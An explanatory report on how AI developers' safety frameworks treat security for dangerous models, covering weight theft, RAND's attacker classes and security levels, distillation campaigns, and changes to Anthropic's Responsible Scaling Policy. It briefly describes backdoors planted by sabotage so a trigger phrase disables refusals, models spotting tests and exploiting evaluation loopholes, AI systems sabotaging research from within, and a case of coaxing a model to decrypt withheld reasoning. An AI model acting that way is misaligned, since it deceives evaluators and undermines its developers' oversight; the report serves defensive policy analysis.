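# How AI developers' safety frameworks define adequate security for dangerous models

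## Why do safety frameworks ask for security at all?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make one of its models dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets out what it will do once a model has them. Frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have much the same core. The developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger protections if a model has them. Some of those protections limit what users can get out of the model, while others are security measures, such as access controls, monitoring and locked rooms, that keep people from stealing the model or tampering with it.

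AI companies promised security before any safety framework existed. In July 2023, seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased models, but it set no required level of security. Anthropic published the first framework that September and tied the strength of security to what a model can do. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

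Fewer have done so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so the number has probably grown. All of the twelve except Naver include measures to protect the model from theft. Nine of those eleven also define a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection, while Cohere and NVIDIA do not.

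### What a thief gets

A thief who wants a model needs its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts to make the model work. The weights hold the results of nearly all the expensive work of building a model, and anyone who has them and some fairly standard software can run it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Running a model of that size takes specialised chips, but a thief can rent those.

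Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers send requests to those servers. Most safeguards depend on this arrangement. Filters block dangerous requests and answers, and the developer monitors for suspicious accounts and bans them. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy runs without them on someone else's hardware.

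Refusals are slightly different, because the developer trains the model to decline certain requests and a thief who takes the weights gets that training too. But further training can undo it for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives as a main reason for security that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

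A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. When a user finds a way around the filters of a hosted model, the developer can patch the filters the same day or withdraw the model. Neither step affects a stolen copy, which the thief can pass on to any number of people. A developer's promises about filters and refusals therefore hold only as long as nobody steals the weights.

### From threat to decision

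A hypothetical example shows how concern about weapons leads developers to include security requirements in their safety frameworks. Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron that has become good at biology.

1. **Threat.** The developer describes a plausible path to serious harm. In Heron's case, someone with a little scientific schooling wants to make a known pathogen, would normally get stuck, and uses the model to get unstuck.

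2. **Capability threshold.** The developer turns that story into a level of ability. OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, is that the model gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar line, with an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. Heron's developer writes its threshold down in advance, before it knows how much money it would lose by holding the model back.

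3. **Evaluation.** The developer then tests whether Heron has reached the threshold. Biologists put long questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with and without the model's help, and the testers measure the difference. Anthropic used both an uplift trial and tests of how far the model could automate the acquisition of a pathogen when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.

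4. **Required protection.** If Heron is at or near the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards on its use and for a security standard. A developer can write the standard as a list of measures or as a class of attacker to hold off; the research organisation RAND has published a scale of the second kind.

5. **Decision.** With the protections in place, the developer can release Heron. Without them it holds the release back, or stops development. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

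Security has to be in place earlier than the other protections, because a thief can take Heron's weights as soon as they exist, while a stranger can't ask it questions until its release. For a model at its High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before deployment and security controls during development. Stopping development doesn't fully solve the problem, because the half-trained weights are still on the servers and somebody has to guard or delete them.

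The evaluation is probably the weakest step. Results near a threshold are often ambiguous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That was cautious, but the report also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. If this happened with Heron, its weights would stay under the weaker standard.

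A more basic objection is that the attacker in step 1 is not the attacker in step 4. A novice who needs help with undergraduate biology is not going to break into a leading AI company. Those who could, such as an intelligence service or a skilled criminal group, may not need Heron to make a known pathogen. Theft matters under this threshold only if the thief sells the weights, publishes them, or loses them to someone else. That seems plausible, given how easily files spread, but it is an extra assumption. The argument doesn't need it for other abilities, because a state that steals a model capable of automating AI research, or of finding flaws in software, can use it directly.

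The value of one developer's security also depends on how secure its rivals are. If another company has a model about as capable as Heron and guards it poorly, the thief will target that company instead. Google DeepMind calls this a collective-action problem and argues that the social value of any one developer's security falls significantly if others don't take similar measures. It adds that the security it thinks may be needed will take time to build, which is a reason to start before an evaluation shows that it is necessary.

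### Weights, secrets and sabotage

Besides its weights, a developer might want to protect its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods and designs that would help a rival build a similar model. Someone who steals the secrets behind Heron still needs chips, data and several months to build such a model, whereas someone who steals the weights has Heron that day. But the thief with the secrets can then go on to build Heron's successors as well.

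Training secrets are harder to guard than model weights. Weights are large files, so a developer can limit how much data leaves its systems and investigate any large transfer. But an important training technique may fit in a paragraph, and an engineer who remembers it can take it to a new employer.

In sabotage, the attacker changes the training data or the code so that Heron comes out with a flaw, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its refusals. The developer then releases the model, unaware of the flaw. Limits on outgoing data do not help, because the attacker takes nothing. The developer defends against sabotage by controlling who can alter the data and the code, having a second person review each change, and recording who made it.

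Most attention has gone to securing model weights. METR lists nine elements that recur across the frameworks. Weight security is one of them, but algorithmic secrets and the integrity of training are not listed separately. Individual developers may still cover these, though a promise to secure the weights does not by itself protect either.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a developer secured its model's weights perfectly, others could still copy much of what the model can do through distillation. This means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), so that the student picks up many of the teacher's abilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the method as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and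 preventing distillation attacks* (2026), laboratories regularly distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over rivals who distil a developer's model without permission. They don't need to break into anything, because they can send the model requests as customers do.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not require stolen files, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes an effort to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record that the company's models produce while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users, and it makes valuable training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI's system sends the reasoning to the customer's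 software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. Some operators took a block from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. They did not break the encryption or compromise a database.

OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July, The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reported. OpenAI linked a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 came from distillation. The number of requests doesn't measure damage, since OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, gave no success rate.

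Developers can make this kind of copying harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, a post of 12 October 2026, Anthropic estimated that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data from its Claude models, based on what it called early evidence. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and a developer can count only the harvesting it recognises. The estimate also seems to be mostly about hidden reasoning, because the measure that The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quoted from the post was the amount of reasoning text that distillers extracted.

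The visible answers are harder to withhold, because customers pay for them. A distiller can also get them without querying the model, by buying other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singled out this route as hard to close.

Distillation is a safety problem because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of an adversary who distils a model's skill at cyber operations, then uses the student model for attacks that the original would have refused to help with. Blocking dangerous answers may not prevent this. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless answers about code and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful to an attacker.

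Weight security is still worthwhile. Someone distilling a model needs another model to train, a lot of computing power and a great many answers from the original, and gets only an imperfect imitation. Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model at once, possibly before its release, including abilities that the developer's filters keep from every customer. But the two threats require mostly different defences. Distillation happens through the service that the developer sells, so the developer has to guard against it by checking accounts, limiting use and detecting suspicious requests. A developer could meet a very high security standard for its weights and still have a good part of Heron's abilities copied through distillation.

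### When the developer gives the weights away

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, a standard for securing them against theft serves no purpose. Like the thief described above, anyone who downloads such a model can run it without filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall it.

Safety then depends entirely on the decision to release. Before publishing Heron's weights, its developer has to ask what people could do with the model once they have removed its safeguards. Security still matters until release, since a thief could take the weights before the evaluations are finished, and a saboteur's hidden flaw would reach everyone who downloads the model.

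Open release also affects developers who keep their weights closed. Once a model with a given dangerous ability is free to download, guarding another model with the same ability prevents much less harm. A closed developer could reasonably cite this as grounds for relaxing its security standard for that ability, but not for abilities that only its own model has.

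## How is the strength of security measured?

A claim of "strong security" is informative only if it specifies which attackers the security would stop. The best-known scale is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level against each, from SL1 to SL5. Several developers' frameworks use its terms. The scale covers the theft or copying of weights, but not sabotage, misuse through the ordinary service or the protection of algorithmic secrets.

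### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The researchers read the security literature and interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31), including government specialists, industry security professionals and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They then listed 38 routes, in nine groups, by which someone could reach a model's weights. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

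| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption it relies on |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
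| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distilling the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from the signals that hardware gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Good defences in one group don't make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights to someone who bribes an engineer. Some attacks also use very cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable mentioned by RAND that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

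The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (over 80%). They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Social engineering (manipulating staff into giving access) scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for organised criminals. An armed break-in scored 1 for everyone below state level and 4 for a state's top-priority operations.

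These scores are rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the researchers settled on what they call a "center of mass" of opinion because many answers were not numbers they could average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They agreed much less about spying, physical intrusion and what states can do, which is a problem because those attacks separate the higher levels from the lower ones.

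### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes "operational capacities", or OC1 to OC5, and describes each by a comparable team, the time it has and the money it can spend on one operation.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
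| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, backed by a state | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
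| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, backed by a state | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An OC class describes an operation, not the organisation behind it. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they care about most. A promise to stop "state actors" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says how badly the state wants the model. A developer at SL4 might hold off most routine attempts by a leading intelligence service and still lose its weights once a government makes them a priority. That seems a fairly natural step if the model matters to national security.

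The budgets also understate what a state brings to an operation because they leave out the tools, access and trained staff that it has built up over decades and can reuse at little extra cost. The researchers mostly had foreign governments in mind. Protecting a model from the developer's own government is much harder if that government is willing to use its powers at home.

OC3 includes both insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, and outsiders, such as a criminal gang. They attack in different ways, but were grouped together because a robust defence against either takes a similar amount of investment. A developer that claims protection against OC3 but exempts some of its insiders is therefore claiming only part of SL3.

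### What each level requires

For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the measures that a system at that level would probably need. It used the scores to place most measures, assigning a measure that blocks a given route to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of using that route successfully. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

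SL1 should stop amateurs. Ordinary business software and a reputable cloud provider supply much of what it requires: two-factor login, access to the weights only for relevant groups of staff, and a log of who opened them.

SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The developer keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, gives staff physical security keys for logging in, and has an outside firm test the defences. SL2 does not cover attacks by insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

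Security at SL3 must also withstand insiders and criminal syndicates. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and must use software that makes copying them difficult. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The developer also maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights if the other fails completely.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by states. At this level, the developer keeps the weights in physically separate setups, with hardware limits on how much data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, which processes the weights in a protected area of the chip that other software on the machine can't read. The benchmark is four independent layers of defence and a security team of about 100 people.

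SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and the system has eight independent layers of security.

### One stolen login

Suppose an attacker wants Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, and starts by going after a researcher's login.

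At SL2, the developer mainly tries to make logins hard to steal. A researcher might type her password into a fake page, but the password is useless without her physical key, which the system requires again after about a minute. An attacker therefore has to take over her laptop and act while she is logged in. If he succeeds, he has all her access, which at SL2 can include the weights. The logs will record the theft but may not stop it.

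A developer at SL3 assumes that an attacker will get this far. The researcher's account now lets her run code on Heron's weights but not read them, and it limits how much data she can take out. One of RAND's examples is a limit of 1 gigabyte a month, which would make a one-terabyte model take more than 80 years to steal. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, and automated monitoring looks for unusual traffic. The attacker has to find a flaw in the software that enforces these controls or collect many more logins.

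The margin is smaller than those numbers suggest. The same example allows up to 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could take the terabyte in 20 months. The attacker might not need all of it, because a compressed or partial copy could still be dangerous. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size, which would cut the time to two months or less. RAND also suggests a far stricter limit, capping total output per year at 1% of the weights' size.

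At SL4 the developer no longer trusts software with the critical steps. The researcher's account can reach Heron only through special-purpose hardware that accepts a few simple kinds of request and cannot run other code. The outgoing connections are physically too slow to carry more than a small part of the weights in a year (the suggested limit is 5%). An attacker with two employees' logins might try to propose and approve a malicious change overnight, but a compulsory wait of at least 24 hours gives other people time to notice. He can't alter the logs to hide what he did, because they travel over a one-way link to a separate network. The logins are only a small part of what he needs, and he would probably do better to target the hardware suppliers or the staff.

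The experts disagreed about whether limits like these are practical. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly eight billion words of English. A popular service would use that up quickly unless the developer ran many separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights. Some experts thought output limits were extremely useful and caused little trouble for legitimate users. Others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

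### How far off are SL4 and SL5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. SL4 also had gaps. Confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for production, and RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the necessary isolation. Experts disagreed about what the top levels should contain. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

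Since then, the SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn the top level, SL5, into something a developer could build. *Security* (2025), a talk by one of its leaders, described about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a later count of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026.

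The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk on SL5 as an "overlay", NIST's term for a set of controls adapted to a particular kind of system, and another on a RAND standard for SL3. These are talks, not finished standards, but an auditor could one day check a developer against documents like these, which nobody can properly do with the 2024 benchmarks.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for SL5 data centres that developers could build today with proven technologies. It combines strict partitions, one-way data links, and formal methods, which use mathematics to check that a system behaves as specified. This is a big change from "currently not possible", but the design is only for running finished models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. Developers also have to train their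 models and let researchers experiment on them, and isolation hinders that work much more. The proposal is also still a design, not a facility that has withstood an attack.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out a separate scale for algorithmic secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, with five security levels matched to five classes of attacker. They identified 44 ways to obtain such secrets. Their main safeguard is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel, remote work and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets, so a claim to have reached "level 4" is incomplete unless the developer specifies what it is protecting.

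### Three ways to write a requirement

A developer can write a security requirement as an attacker to stop, as a list of controls, or as a comparison with its peers.

When a developer names the attackers it means to stop, outsiders can see whether it is aiming at criminals or intelligence services, and whether it has left out insiders. This doesn't show whether the defence would work. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that it does, because the most capable attackers often go undetected for years. The best available test is to pay skilled people to attempt the theft, but outsiders learn from this only if the developer publishes the results or lets someone else run the test.

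Controls are much easier to check, and several general schemes already exist. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, written mainly for US government systems. A developer can say that it follows the catalogue, but NIST does not certify this. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls and justifies any it leaves out, and an accredited auditor can then certify the result. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against published criteria. The fuller version of the report covers a period of months. Companies usually share the report only with customers and partners who agree to keep it confidential.

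An outsider can learn from these that an auditor looked, when, and at which systems. The scope is easy to overlook, and a certificate might cover the systems that serve customers but not the research cluster that holds Heron's weights. Passing such an audit also doesn't show that a state-backed team of 100 would fail to get in. RAND's benchmarks give some idea of the gap. Of the dozens of items in SL4, only one is having controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a demanding US government baseline for cloud services that draws on SP 800-53.

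General schemes also lack measures specific to AI. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, found no security standard written for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value and their likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July 2026, starts to fill the gap. It analyses threats and proposes basic recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

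RAND's levels mix the two approaches, which causes some confusion because "SL3" can mean either the goal of stopping criminal syndicates and insiders or the benchmark list. The researchers say that the lists are not a complete standard and that a developer may reach the same goal by other means. That is sensible engineering advice, but it lets a developer claim SL3 while skipping measures on the list, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the substitutes are as good.

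A developer might define its security requirement relative to its peers, promising security "in line with other leading developers". This standard rises as practice improves, and it partly answers the collective-action problem that Google DeepMind raised, since no company has to bear much higher costs than its rivals. But outsiders can check whether a developer meets it only if the peers publish what they do, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private. It also sets no minimum, so if every developer's security is weak, they all meet the requirement.

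### Attackers with strong AI

RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but AI changes how much a given number of people can do. A gang of ten whose AI systems do the work of another 90 has much of the technical capacity of OC4. It still lacks some of a state's advantages, such as legal cover, access to communications networks and trained agents who could get hired by the developer.

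The researchers noted that seven of the 38 routes, including social engineering and password cracking, could change very rapidly. They suspected that targeted phishing would be among the first attacks to benefit from AI.

The bigger problem is probably zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker with 50 of them can get through defences that would stop an attacker with two. This is largely why the benchmarks rise from two independent layers at SL3 to four and then eight at higher levels. The experts gave OC3 attackers only a 20–40% chance of having zero-days on a large scale, against 60–80% for OC4. If AI lets a criminal gang find flaws in bulk, two layers are probably too few to stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

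Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws, and a developer can search its own code before anyone else sees it. But the developer also depends on other companies' software and has to wait for their fixes. Once a fix is available, SL3 allows up to seven days to install a critical update on production systems. Finding flaws faster also doesn't protect against bribery or a compromised supplier.

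The five classes will probably hold up, because they describe amounts of capability. RAND says that the names attached to them are only examples and that the definitions take precedence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used five classes in 2026. The assumption about who belongs in which class does go out of date, and this affects the three kinds of requirement differently. As criminals get better AI, a promise to stop them becomes harder to keep. A promise to maintain a fixed list of controls is as easy to keep as before, but the controls protect less. A promise to match one's peers helps only if those peers respond to the change.

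## What does Anthropic promise, and how has the promise changed?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since publishing it in September 2023. Under the original policy, if a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to meet a fixed security standard or stop. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed mainly to publishing security goals and reporting on its progress.

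The policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and more capable models need higher levels. Each level has a security standard, against theft and tampering, and a deployment standard, against misuse. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 is for models past the first weapons-related threshold, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

| Version | In force from | Main effect on security |
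|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Specific safeguards for each level, and a pause if the company can't put them in place |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Results to achieve instead of specific safeguards, with a clearer list of attackers |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | ASL-4 security for models that dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Wider exemption for insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals and industry recommendations instead of fixed requirements |
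| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Same structure as 3.0, with clarifications and more provision for outside review |

### From listed controls to named attackers

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 retained this commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

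Anthropic's description of adequate security changed sooner. Version 1.0 listed specific operational and technical safeguards for ASL-3, while version 2.0 set an overall goal and criteria for showing that the company had achieved it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), this let the company adapt its safeguards as it learned more. That is a fair reason, since lists of controls go out of date, but outsiders lost specific safeguards they could have checked one by one.

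Much of the detail reappeared in a separate plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and called non-binding. The plan included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, office searches for listening devices, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic could drop any of these measures without breaking its policy.

Version 2.0 also removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation. Anthropic reasoned that these models had not reached a harmful capability threshold, so copying their abilities did little damage.

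Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) tied security requirements more closely to a model's ability to do AI research. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which meant protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy did not specify which controls ASL-4 would involve.

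### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers this covered.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
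| Employees | Only those with no access to systems that process the weights |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days | No |

Anthropic leaves out the strongest outside attackers because it expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do. It promised further testing to confirm this. The argument works fairly well for a model whose main danger is helping novices make known weapons, unless a state steals the weights and then leaks or loses them.

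The exemption for about ten non-state groups may also widen over time. Anthropic defined these groups partly by their ability to build new attacks from zero-days, which are unknown software flaws. If AI gives a hundred criminal gangs that ability, it is unclear whether the standard would still cover those gangs.

To show that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to satisfy four criteria:

1. Threat modelling. The company works out who might attack, what they would want and how they would get it, using established methods such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also says how it will revise this analysis.

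2. Security frameworks. The company follows recognised security standards and extends them where necessary. This covers access to the weights, the safety of the software and hardware used in development, and monitoring, including traps for intruders. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work. It also undertook to follow existing guidance where appropriate, naming RAND's report on model weights, SOC 2 and NIST 800-53 among others.

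3. Audits. The company develops plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expects these to include independent checks of its threat analysis, sample tests of whether controls work, and periodic simulated attacks by outside experts.

4. Third-party environments. The company documents how its models meet the same criteria when they run on a partner's systems, such as those of a cloud provider.

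These criteria leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. The audit criterion, for example, requires plans to audit and a report to management, so the company could satisfy it without publishing any findings. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

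Anthropic made firmer commitments about what it would do if it fell short. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it at once, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If that was impossible too, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

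Even then, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

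### Which employees count as insiders?

On 14 May 2025, days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what the standard covered. Under version 2.1, it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes any insider who is either "sophisticated" or state-compromised.

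The new definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends on access, not skill. It applies to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic", and the standard covers only them. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and only the footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal a model.

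Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, used the same definitions. A salesperson who can't get access to the servers that run Heron is a basic insider, so the standard covers any attempt she makes to steal the weights. An engineer who can request two hours of access to fix a fault is a sophisticated insider, even if he has never hacked anything and acts alone out of a grudge. The standard doesn't cover an attempt by him, though the older wording probably would have.

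Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3. For weapons, it worries about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. Few employees could steal the model, so it thinks they don't change the risk much. For models that automate research, it worries mostly about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within, which doesn't require theft.

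The argument about weapons seems weak. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but a single engineer who posts the weights online permanently gives everyone a model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. The argument about research automation leaves out one of the more obvious reasons to steal such a model, which is that a state could use it to speed up its own AI programme.

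The version of ASL-3 that took effect was easier to meet than the one in force two weeks earlier. The timing makes it look as though Anthropic weakened the standard just before having to meet it, but that may be unfair, since the stated reasons for the change don't depend on the date.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it hadn't confirmed this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. A later section covers whether they met the standard.

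Anthropic planned its defences around six kinds of attack: compromised employee devices, tampering with suppliers' software, physical intrusion or coercion, break-ins to cloud systems, attempts to expand limited access, and the extraction of data. It singled out four improvements.

The most unusual control is a limit on how much data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. In May 2025 this control was still "preliminary". Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests they weren't low enough yet. Anthropic gave no figure, so outsiders can't compare the limit with RAND's examples.

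Two-party control requires an employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone. The control also makes theft harder for the engineer in the Heron example, so Anthropic's actual defences against insiders may be stronger than it promises. But the standard doesn't require them to be strong enough to stop him.

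Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on employees' devices and tightened its review of changes to sensitive code. Developers must sign their changes cryptographically, particular teams are responsible for critical parts of the code, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps with routine reviews, which saves time but gives an AI model some role in protecting the systems that hold AI models.

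Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside its expected range. It also held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. Its list of further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some controls evidently had exceptions when the standard took effect, but Anthropic did not say how many or how serious they were.

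### What did version 3.0 do?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a different structure. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by rules for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. One appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and a later one contains notes on the ASLs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the same main parts.

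Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the rewrite that it was separating what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every developer should do. The full scheme of dangerous abilities and matching protections is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own security plans are in the roadmap. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

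The policy still requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how well its protections work. These reports must address any gap between Anthropic's actual security and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

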